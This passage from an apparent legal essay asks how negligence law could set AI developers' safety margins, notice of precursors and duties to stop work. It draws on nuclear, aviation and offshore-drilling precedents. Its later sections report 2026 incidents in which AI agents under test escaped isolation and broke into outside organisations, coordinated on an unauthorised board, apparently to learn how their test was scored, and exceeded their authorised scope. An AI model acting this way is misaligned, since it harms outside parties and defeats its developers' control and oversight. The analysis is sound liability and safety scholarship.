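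His other reasons were about juries. He agreed with the trial judge that letting jurors decide what was reasonably achievable would essentially create a negligence standard. Jurors would then decide, plant by plant, how safe nuclear plants must be, although federal law left that to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An operator acting "in the utmost good faith and diligence" could still lose, because it could not know in advance how low was low enough.

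The operators won the argument over ALARA but still lost on breach. They had conceded that radioactivity at the edge of the site exceeded the concentration limit, and Scirica held that this established breach, even if no plaintiff had been standing where the excess occurred and even though the release happened in an accident instead of normal operation. Each plaintiff still had to prove exposure to the radiation and a resulting injury.

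A fixed limit therefore helps both sides. The operator can measure its releases and know whether it has complied, and a plaintiff can prove breach from an instrument reading, without experts disputing what more the operator could have done. Two juries hearing the same evidence should also reach the same answer.

The dose limit also included a safety margin. When regulators first set public dose limits in 1957, they said that the standards provided "a very substantial margin of safety". In 1960 they explained that they would have chosen lower limits if these had been practical, and that considerably higher ones would not have been excessively hazardous. The court did not need to add an open-ended margin, partly because an expert agency had already built one into the limit. The NRC later revised that choice, cutting the public limit from 0.5 rem to 0.1 rem in 1991.

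The ruling depends heavily on nuclear statutes, which may limit its reach beyond nuclear power. Congress had given people injured by a nuclear accident a federal claim, and the Third Circuit had already decided that federal law displaced state law on the standard of care. In a case against an electricity company, another federal appeals court had similarly called the NRC's regulations "the sole measure" of the defendants' duty, as the NRC (1994) reported. Hurwitz and Lu's survey found that, outside such a scheme, complying with a regulation usually helps a defendant but does not settle the case.

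An AI developer cannot simply adopt Scirica's argument about juries. He objected that ALARA would turn into a negligence standard, but AI developers are already subject to negligence law. If a court refused to consider safety margins, it would have no federal limit to use instead, and the jury would still have to decide what was reasonable.

The developer could still use his reasoning about fair warning. If experts can disagree about a margin with no way to settle it, a jury may pick a number after the accident that nobody could have known beforehand. Outside the nuclear field, this is a reason for judges to require a clear account of what the developer should have done, but it does not entitle them to dismiss the claim.

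### Margins in AI development

Some AI developers already set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A company can add a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. If the threshold is solving 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the company might introduce the safeguards at 60 per cent.

A company can also treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It classified the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it gave the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex the same classification for cybersecurity, again as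 a precaution.

The biology classification came eleven months before OpenAI reported that one of its models could help novices create known biological threats. The classification shows that it is practical for a company to act before it is certain, which would help a plaintiff prove that a similar precaution was feasible for a competitor. The later finding does not prove that the classification was right, because it concerned a different model.

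In Europe, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, contains an explicit requirement for a margin. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of uncertainty in three areas:

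- The source of the risk, for example because the model may improve after the company has assessed it.
- The assessment, for example because testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before.
- The safeguards, for example because users may find a way around them.

Before putting a model on the market, signatories must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. The code therefore gives an expert witness a good list of what a margin should cover. But it sets no number equivalent to 1.5, so a jury would have to decide what is "appropriate for the systemic risk", which is much the same question that Scirica did not want jurors to answer about ALARA.

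### Measurement error in tests of ability

A safety factor of 1.5 is useful for a wing because engineers can measure both the load on it and its strength. Tests of AI ability are much less precise, and measurements by the research organisation METR show how large the error can be.

METR uses time horizons to estimate how difficult a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model should complete half the time. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts the model's 50 per cent time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is more than six times the bottom.

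Suppose a developer promised stronger isolation for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours. No company is known to use this threshold, and a time horizon measures ability, not danger. With the aircraft factor of 1.5, the developer would add the isolation at about 27 hours. A reading of 16 hours would not trigger it, even though the interval extends well past 40 hours. To keep the top of an interval this wide below 40 hours, the developer would have to act at about 12 hours, which is a safety factor of 3.4. Even that calculation treats 16 hours as the best estimate, although METR gave it as a minimum.

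The problem comes partly from a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but new models may then become too capable for those tasks to measure as well.

The interval does not account for all of the error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how the analyst's choices affect the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Its time horizon was about 12 hours using all the tasks, but just over 7 hours using only those whose details were not public. Most of the difference came from a handful of public tasks on which the model did very well, apparently without having trained on them. METR considered either approach reasonable, so two honest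 experts could use the same test runs to give a jury figures that differ by about 40 per cent.

METR's method of fitting a curve to the results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when its performance improves. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised the estimate for long ones. METR found that most reasonable changes to the method lower the latest models' 50 per cent time horizons, and a developer's expert would mention this finding.

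The choice of task matters even more than the choice of method. METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the software and research tasks it originally measured. A safety margin stated in hours is therefore of little use until the parties agree on which kind of task resembles the hazard in dispute.

A safety margin must also last until the next test. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that two newer models substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If a developer needs six months to build a safeguard, it should allow for abilities to grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the November rate and 2.4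 at the February rate, so a margin based on the November estimate would have been too small under the February one.

A jury therefore cannot apply an AI margin the way an inspector applies the factor of 1.5. It could more easily apply a rule about uncertainty, such as one requiring the developer to use the stronger safeguards unless its tests give good reason to believe the model is below the threshold. OpenAI followed roughly this approach in its two precautionary classifications. A juror can understand the rule without choosing a number, although experts would still argue about what counts as good reason.

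Under this rule, a developer with an interval as wide as 8.5 to 55 hours can rarely rule out much, so it would apply the strongest safeguards to many models that do not need them. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is closer monitoring, but the burden in the Hand formula rises quickly if it is a filter that also turns away legitimate medical researchers, or a delay of several months.

### A developer with no margin

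The difficulty of choosing a safety margin does not excuse a developer that has none. A jury can often find that precautions fell below a reasonable level without deciding exactly where that level is. Similarly, in *Carroll Towing*, Hand found the barge owner at fault without deciding what reasonable care required at night.

A developer with no safety margin adds safeguards only after a test puts the model at or above the threshold. If the test is as likely to read too low as too high, a model exactly at the threshold will score below it about half the time, and the developer will then release it with the weaker safeguards. A developer that knows its test can be wrong by a factor of two has no good reason to treat a score just below the threshold as proof that the model is safe.

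Causation is harder for the plaintiff, because she must show that a reasonable margin would have made a difference. Suppose her expert and the developer's disagree about the right factor, but both put it between 1.2 and 3. If the model's test result was 90 per cent of the threshold, even a factor of 1.2 would have triggered the safeguards, since it requires action at 83 per cent. The jury can then find for the plaintiff on this point without choosing between the experts. If the result was 50 per cent, only a factor of at least 2 would have required action, so the plaintiff must persuade the jury that any smaller factor was unreasonable. She must also show that the safeguards would have prevented her loss.

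This approach also meets much of Scirica's concern about fair warning. Any developer can know in advance that its tests contain errors and that it needs to allow for them. A developer that chose a factor of 2, explained why and was then unlucky is like the diligent operator Scirica wanted to protect. A jury should be slow to find it negligent just because an expert would have preferred 2.5.

In the cold-storage case, the developer may not need a numerical margin, because it could have built a second barrier without measuring the model's hacking ability precisely. But that barrier would have to be independent of the first. If both ran on the same isolation software, the flaw that let the model through the first would probably have let it through the second, and the storage firm could not show that a second barrier would have saved its stock.

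## Precursor events and near misses as legal notice

A developer that cannot measure how close its model is to a danger can still learn from what the model has already done. If a model has escaped from one test without harming anyone, the developer will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next escape. The first escape, which engineers would call a precursor, gave the developer legal notice, meaning that the developer knew of the danger or had enough information that it should have known.

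### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In 1978, a committee reviewing the 1975 study of reactor risk recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors as they appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and released the first major report in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

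NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works today:

1. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, such as a failure of safety equipment.
2. The Idaho National Laboratory compares the reports with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power. About 85 per cent of reports drop out here. One item on the list is a catch-all, covering any event that the reviewers' experience tells them could have led to core damage.
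3. An NRC analyst looks at the remaining events and drops those that a simple check can rule out, for example because the damaged equipment could still have done its job.
4. For the rest, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, changes it to match the event, and calculates how likely core damage was.
5. A second analyst checks the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

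If the event disturbed the running of the reactor, the analyst treats the disturbance as certain and calculates the remaining chance of core damage. The analyst counts equipment that failed as failed, but applies the usual failure rate to equipment that worked, because it might not have. Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling, one of its two emergency pumps does not start, and the other works. If the second pump usually fails once in 100 attempts, and the operators would then fail to restore cooling once in 10, the remaining chance of core damage was 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

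If equipment was broken but nothing called on it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. For example, an emergency generator might have been out of order for a month in which the chance of losing outside power was 0.3 per cent. If the fault raised the chance of core damage after a power loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the increase in risk was 0.003 × (0.01 − 0.0001), or about 3 in 100,000. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

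An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, although the NRC sets a higher bar for some shutdowns to exclude routine ones. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC reports the event to Congress as a "significant" precursor. The NRC documented 138 precursors in one ten-year period. The latest significant one, in 2002, involved several faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel.

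An event can qualify as a precursor even if nobody did anything wrong, for instance because a pump was out for planned maintenance. Analysts also search up to a year of the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time, since two minor faults can be dangerous together. Most of the plant models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so their scores don't cover those risks and analysts have to judge them in other ways.

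### When an earlier incident counts as notice

In a negligence case, an earlier incident makes it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable and gives the jury a reason to use a higher probability of harm in the Hand formula. It also supplies a date from which the defendant should have known of the risk, as the 1951 textbook warning did in *Roe*.

American courts generally require an earlier incident to be substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit. This rule prevents a plaintiff from using a company's unrelated mishaps to persuade the jury that the company is careless in general.

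How similar an earlier incident must be to the plaintiff's accident depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In *Barker v. Deere & Co.* (1995), a tractor rollover case, the Third Circuit required substantial similarity when the plaintiff offered other accidents as direct evidence of a design defect. In *Exum v. General Electric Co.* (1987), where a restaurant worker was burned by hot oil from a fryer, the D.C. Circuit accepted considerably less similarity to show notice. The earlier incident then only has to be similar enough to have alerted the defendant to the danger.

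Suppose the cold-storage developer's model had escaped once before, through a different flaw in different isolation software. The earlier escape would be good evidence that the developer knew its models could get out, though poor evidence that the software in the later escape was badly designed. The developer could not keep this evidence from the jury merely because the first escape did no damage, since a harmless escape reveals the danger just as well as a harmful one. But an escape after the freezers shut down could not have given the developer any notice.

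### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse had its first significant precursor on 24 September 1977. A relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened nine times and then stuck open. The reactor lost water through the valve, but the water level in the pressurizer rose, so the operators believed the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. The incident had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

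On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency water. This time the reactor had been close to full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors, and its engineers had understood the problem since 1977. One of them, Bert Dunn, confirmed in a deposition on file with the NRC that he and a colleague named Kelly had been discussing it before Kelly wrote an internal memo on 1 November that year. In February 1978 Dunn wrote his own memo, warning that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The company sent its customers no new instructions before the accident.

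The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for the situation that arose in the accident. An NRC official had raised the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility had analysed it independently.

The NRC later scored the 1977 incident at 1 in 1,000, just enough to make it significant. Babcock & Wilcox could not have used that score at the time because the scoring programme did not yet exist. The score would not have singled the incident out either, since the NRC scored a March 1978 event at Rancho Seco, a California plant, at 3 in 10. Dunn's memo is much better evidence of notice. He wrote it before the accident, explained how the accident could happen, and called for a simple precaution, a letter telling operators when not to cut off the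 water.

A court would probably have found the two incidents substantially similar because they began in the same way. Only the second destroyed a reactor, because the incidents differed in power level and in how long the valve stayed open.

General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion, largely for failing to pass on what it had learned. The manufacturer blamed the plant's operators. The companies settled in January 1983, during the trial. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported that the utility would receive rebates of up to $37 million, less than 1 per cent of the claim, on equipment and services it bought from the manufacturer over ten years.

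The case settled, so no judge decided whether the 1977 incident obliged Babcock & Wilcox to warn its customers. The small sum does not show that the argument about notice was weak, because the utility had failings too. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both the manufacturer and the utility's companies had, in important cases, failed to gather, analyse or act on safety information.

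The utility also sued the NRC for failing to warn it. In 1984 the Third Circuit held that the discretionary function exception, which protects the federal government from suits over its policy judgements, barred the claim, according to ELR's *General Pub. Utils. Corp. v. United States* (1984).

A manufacturer in the same position today would face a clearer rule. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) on product liability, published in 1998, makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The test includes whether the seller could identify the people at risk and reach them. Babcock & Wilcox had only a few customers and knew them all. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers also knows its customers, and can change the model for all of them at once, but a company that has let anyone download its model may not know who is using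 it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused the software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, helped the crew regain control, and they landed safely. The crew's report left out important details. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft, the software did the same thing, and all 189 people on board died.

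The first of these flights was a precursor, but Boeing did not hear about it in time to act, so it was the crash that gave Boeing notice. Within about ten days, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond to a faulty sensor. It also started work on new software. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, before it was ready, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

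Boeing had known of the danger for more than four months before the Ethiopian crash and had issued a bulletin about it. In a negligence case, the parties would have argued about whether the bulletin was enough while airlines waited for the software fix, or whether Boeing should have told them to stop flying the aircraft. No jury decided this, because in November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of those who died in Ethiopia.

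In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to proceed with a suit against Boeing's directors. At that stage, she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. On those allegations, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it, and she called the first crash a red flag that the board had ignored. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

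Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, not to passengers, and carelessness is not enough to breach it. Shareholders must show bad faith, for example that the directors made no genuine attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they knew of a warning and consciously did nothing. Any money recovered goes to the company. The cold-storage firm could not sue the developer's directors on this basis, but it could use the same evidence in a negligence claim against the company. If board minutes showed that nobody had asked about an earlier escape, a jury might conclude that the company had not taken that escape seriously.

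### The AI intrusions of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and in August it published a full account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

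Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These events gave notice to different companies at different times:

| Company | Hazard | Date of notice |
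|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents under test can break into an outside company | 20 July at the latest |
| Anthropic | A badly configured test can let a model into real systems | 30 July at the latest |
| Other developers, including Google and Meta | Models under test can break into outside organisations | About the end of July, when Anthropic's disclosure became public |
| Other developers, including Google and Meta | Large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack | 26 August, when METR published its findings |

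The first two dates are the latest possible dates of notice, because a company can be on notice before its managers realise it. Anthropic's incidents began in April. If one of its models had damaged another company's systems in June, that company could have argued that Anthropic's own records showed the problem and that reasonable monitoring would have found it. The duty to test in *Borel* supports this argument. Anthropic could reply that a few lines in a very large set of records look obvious only to someone who already knows what to search for.

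The incidents also gave notice of only certain hazards. They showed that a model under test may reach computers outside the company, which is specific enough for a developer to choose precautions, such as checking the test's network connections before every run. They would not help a plaintiff whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm himself.

If the cold-storage escape happened in late 2026, the model's developer could point out that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, while its own model was working on an unrelated task. That difference might matter if the storage firm offered the Hugging Face incident to prove a flaw in the isolation software, but it should matter much less if the firm offered the incident to prove notice. If the escape had happened in May, none of these disclosures would have been public, and the firm would need evidence from the developer's own tests to prove notice.

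Notice does not prove breach, because a developer needs time to act, and a jury would have to decide how much. An alarm on outgoing traffic might take days to install, while an independent second barrier could take months. A careful company might postpone its riskiest tests in the meantime.

AI developers have nothing as complete as the NRC's plant models, but they can still ask what stood between an incident and a serious loss. Suppose that a model gets into an outside company's systems and does no damage. The developer estimates that its staff would fail to notice such an intrusion in time in 30 per cent of cases, and that 1 in 20 of the missed intrusions would do $500 million of damage. The expected loss from each intrusion is then 0.3 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $7.5 million. If there were two intrusions last year and the developer expects the same next year, a barrier that stops half of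 them is worth $7.5 million a year. (Again, these figures are invented.)

The past incidents provide a count to replace one of the guesses in this calculation. The count gives only a rough estimate, because two intrusions in a year are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every four years to seven a year. The developer would supply its own estimates of the other two probabilities, and its opponent's expert would challenge them.

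### The case for not looking

Ramakrishnan fears that a developer's lawyer might advise the company to investigate less. A company can cite its own studies to show reasonable care, but proof that it knew of the danger can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. He accepts that reputation and market pressure already discourage companies from publicising their risks, and that liability discourages them further. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can punish them for hiding a danger, and he sees no comparable regime for AI.

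Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. The plaintiff would also still have to prove that this model caused her loss. Ramakrishnan compares a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can keep logs, with one that anybody can download. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victim will often be unable to show which model he used, so the riskier form of release is also harder to trace. Negligence law at least lets a jury hold the choice of release against the company.

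An invented example shows when ignorance pays. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million loss, and that for $3 million the developer could find the fault and cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The work removes $4 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. The developer's own costs look different:

- If it never looks, a plaintiff has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of proving negligence, so its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $2 million.
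- If it looks and fixes the fault, a plaintiff's chance falls to perhaps 20 per cent. Its expected liability is then $0.2 million, and its total cost is $3.2 million.
- If it looks and does nothing, a plaintiff's chance rises to perhaps 90 per cent and punitive damages bring the award to $600 million, so its expected liability is $5.4 million.

The company saves $1.2 million by not looking. The Babcock & Wilcox case partly fits this reasoning, because the utility's case would have been harder without the engineers' memos. But the company's mistake was not acting on those memos. Sending the warning would have cost it almost nothing, so looking for the problem and fixing it was by far the cheapest course.

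The 2026 disclosures are some evidence against Ramakrishnan's view, because OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own failures that future plaintiffs will quote. But the evidence is limited, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter quiet. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they chose not to investigate or disclose, which also limits the evidence.

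### Protecting reports, punishing ignorance and sending in inspectors

Aviation encourages people to report near misses by limiting how others can use the reports. The American reporting system grew out of an accident that, like the one at Three Mile Island, followed a similar near miss. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

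Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to report near misses and other safety incidents to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These rules do not protect an airline from a lawsuit. A separate statute bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the facts its investigators collect.

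If a similar scheme for AI protected everything about an incident, a developer could report an escape, do nothing about it, and then withhold the best evidence of notice from the next victim. It would be better to protect the report and the company's analysis but leave the underlying logs available to plaintiffs. The published lesson would still give every other developer notice. Reports would be hard to anonymise, however, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Anyone in the industry would have recognised OpenAI in an anonymous report of 1,200 agents and an attack on Hugging Face.

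Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could punish ignorance instead, by making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring those experts. He also suggests a penalty for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer already used, which would codify Hand's actual holding in *The T.J. Hooper* and add a punishment.

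In the example above, if failing to look raised a plaintiff's chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, the expected liability for not looking would rise to $4 million, and the developer would do better to find the fault and fix it. Courts could achieve some of this without a statute by taking the duty to test in *Borel* seriously. But every version of the penalty applies only if a plaintiff wins. If nobody connects the harm to the model because the developer didn't investigate, there will be no lawsuit and no penalty. The penalty also has little effect on a company facing a loss so large that it would be insolvent anyway. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can be enough, and he wants regulators or independent experts to have legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks.

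Outside inspectors would help because the company would no longer decide whether to investigate. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident shows that outsiders can produce useful evidence within weeks. The report also gave competitors details they could learn from, and any of them could now be asked what it did in response. But Ramakrishnan points out that organisations like METR depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to their models, and that several of METR's staff used to work for those developers. Inspectors who depend on a company for access have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

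The NRC's programme has a stronger foundation because the law requires plants to report, and because the commissioners insisted that the work remain independent of licensing when the programme moved to the NRC's research office. But legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator will pass on a warning. The NRC already regulated Babcock & Wilcox's reactors in January 1978, when an NRC official described the danger, and it did not tell the utilities either.

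## Stopping work as a legal requirement

A developer that sees something it cannot explain can keep working while it investigates or stop until it understands. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have stopped sooner. A negligence suit normally ends in damages rather than an order to stop, so the court has to decide afterward whether a reasonable developer would have stopped at some point.

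### The offshore rule

In April 2010 a blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed eleven men in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling in the US, made stop-work authority compulsory in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* reproduces the rule, section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule gives all personnel the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, and they may do so without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately.

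Work can restart only after the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that there is no imminent danger, and the decision must be recorded in writing. It makes sense for restarting to be harder than stopping, since restarting by mistake can kill people and an unnecessary stop usually just delays the work.

The rule would not help the cold-storage firm much if a court copied it word for word. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, and ruined food is none of these. It also depends on the worker recognising a danger, and a technician who sees unexplained traffic leaving the test machines may have no particular reason to expect harm. Drilling crews already had a stricter practice for unexplained readings, and that practice was decisive in the Deepwater Horizon case.

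### The failed pressure test

BP operated the Macondo well, and Transocean supplied the rig and its crew. On 20 April 2010 they were preparing to leave the well until BP needed it. Heavy drilling mud was holding down the oil and gas, and the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. They first had to check that the cement and steel casing had sealed the well, using a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well. If the seal is good, the gauge drops to zero and stays there.

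Judge Carl Barbier, who heard the case without a jury, set out the events of that evening in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014):

- By about 5:30 p.m. the readings on the drill pipe were clearly abnormal. Don Vidrine, one of BP's well site leaders, had the crew move the test to a second pipe, the kill line.
- By 6:35 the pressure on the drill pipe had climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, and it stayed there.
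- At 7:55, after half an hour with no flow from the kill line, BP's leaders declared the test a success. Transocean's crew agreed, and they began pumping in seawater.
- At 8:52 Vidrine telephoned Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. The call ended at 9:02.
- At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for an unrelated environmental check. At 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to start again.
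- At about 9:38 oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed that could have shut the well. The first explosion came about ten minutes later.

The kill line had probably given a false reading because a thick leftover material had clogged it. BP had pumped the material into the well to save the cost of disposing of it.

The men on the rig attributed the 1,400-pound pressure reading to a "bladder effect", meaning roughly that heavy mud above a rubber seal was pressing down on it and raising the reading. No witness at the trial had ever heard of anyone using such an effect as a reason to pass a test. Five days after the blowout, one of the well site leaders defended the theory by email, and a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks.

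BP's published investigation left out the call to Houston. Barbier inferred that the investigators had recognised its importance and omitted it to spare BP further blame.

### The source of BP's duty to stop

The federal government was seeking penalties under the Clean Water Act, which sets a higher maximum if an oil spill results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Barbier defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances require. An appeals court had left the definition unclear, so he also considered whether BP had been reckless, and he found against BP on both standards. Vidrine knew that the readings conflicted, and Hafle had told him what that meant. Hafle could have checked the live data on his own computer or asked another question. A new test would have imposed an "extremely light burden". Its first two steps, stopping the pumps and closing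 a valve, would have been enough to secure the well, and the men had 36 minutes after the call to take them.

Under maritime law, he assigned BP 67 per cent of the fault for the disaster and Transocean 30 per cent, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. The remaining 3 per cent went to Halliburton, the cement contractor, whose staff had also been monitoring the well. In November 2014 he refused BP's request to change the findings.

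Stop-work authority played a small part in Barbier's reasoning. Company practice already gave Transocean's crew that authority, and a senior Transocean employee testified that they could have used it "if we saw something wasn't correct". Barbier therefore held that BP could not have forced the crew to continue and that they shared responsibility for misreading the test. But he found BP grossly negligent because of what Vidrine and Hafle knew and did, and that finding would stand even if the rig had had no stop-work policy.

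The duty to stop came from drilling practice. Every expert, including BP's, agreed on what a successful test looks like and that this one could not count as a success. Transocean's expert explained that an inconclusive result is a failure. His rule for a suspected inflow of oil or gas was to shut the well first and work out the cause afterwards. The term "recklessness" described how far BP had fallen below this practice.

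The case is therefore a useful precedent against a developer that ignored a test with a clear meaning. Suppose the cold-storage developer had a rule that no traffic may leave its test machines, and a technician saw some leaving. If his supervisor blamed a logging error and let the run continue without checking, that explanation would be close to the bladder effect. If the developer had no such rule and its experts could honestly disagree about what the traffic meant, the storage firm would first have to persuade the jury that the traffic was a reason to stop the run, and *Deepwater Horizon* would be of little help.

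Barbier was also careful about hindsight. He excused the crew for missing a slight rise in pressure between 9:01 and 9:08, because a small change on a moving screen looks much more significant to an investigator who knows what happened next. But he faulted them for not investigating a larger rise during the environmental check. His decision does not bind a state court hearing a claim against an AI developer, but a judge could use the same method and ask what a competent person would have noticed at each reading.

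### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited that attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

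OpenAI began a wider pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their test environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

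OpenAI now trains these models with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes OpenAI as saying that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote that statement to the jury in a case against any developer that still trained comparable models online.

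OpenAI decided for itself when to restart. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The offshore rule does not require outside approval to restart either, but it does require a written record.

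In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

After its models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

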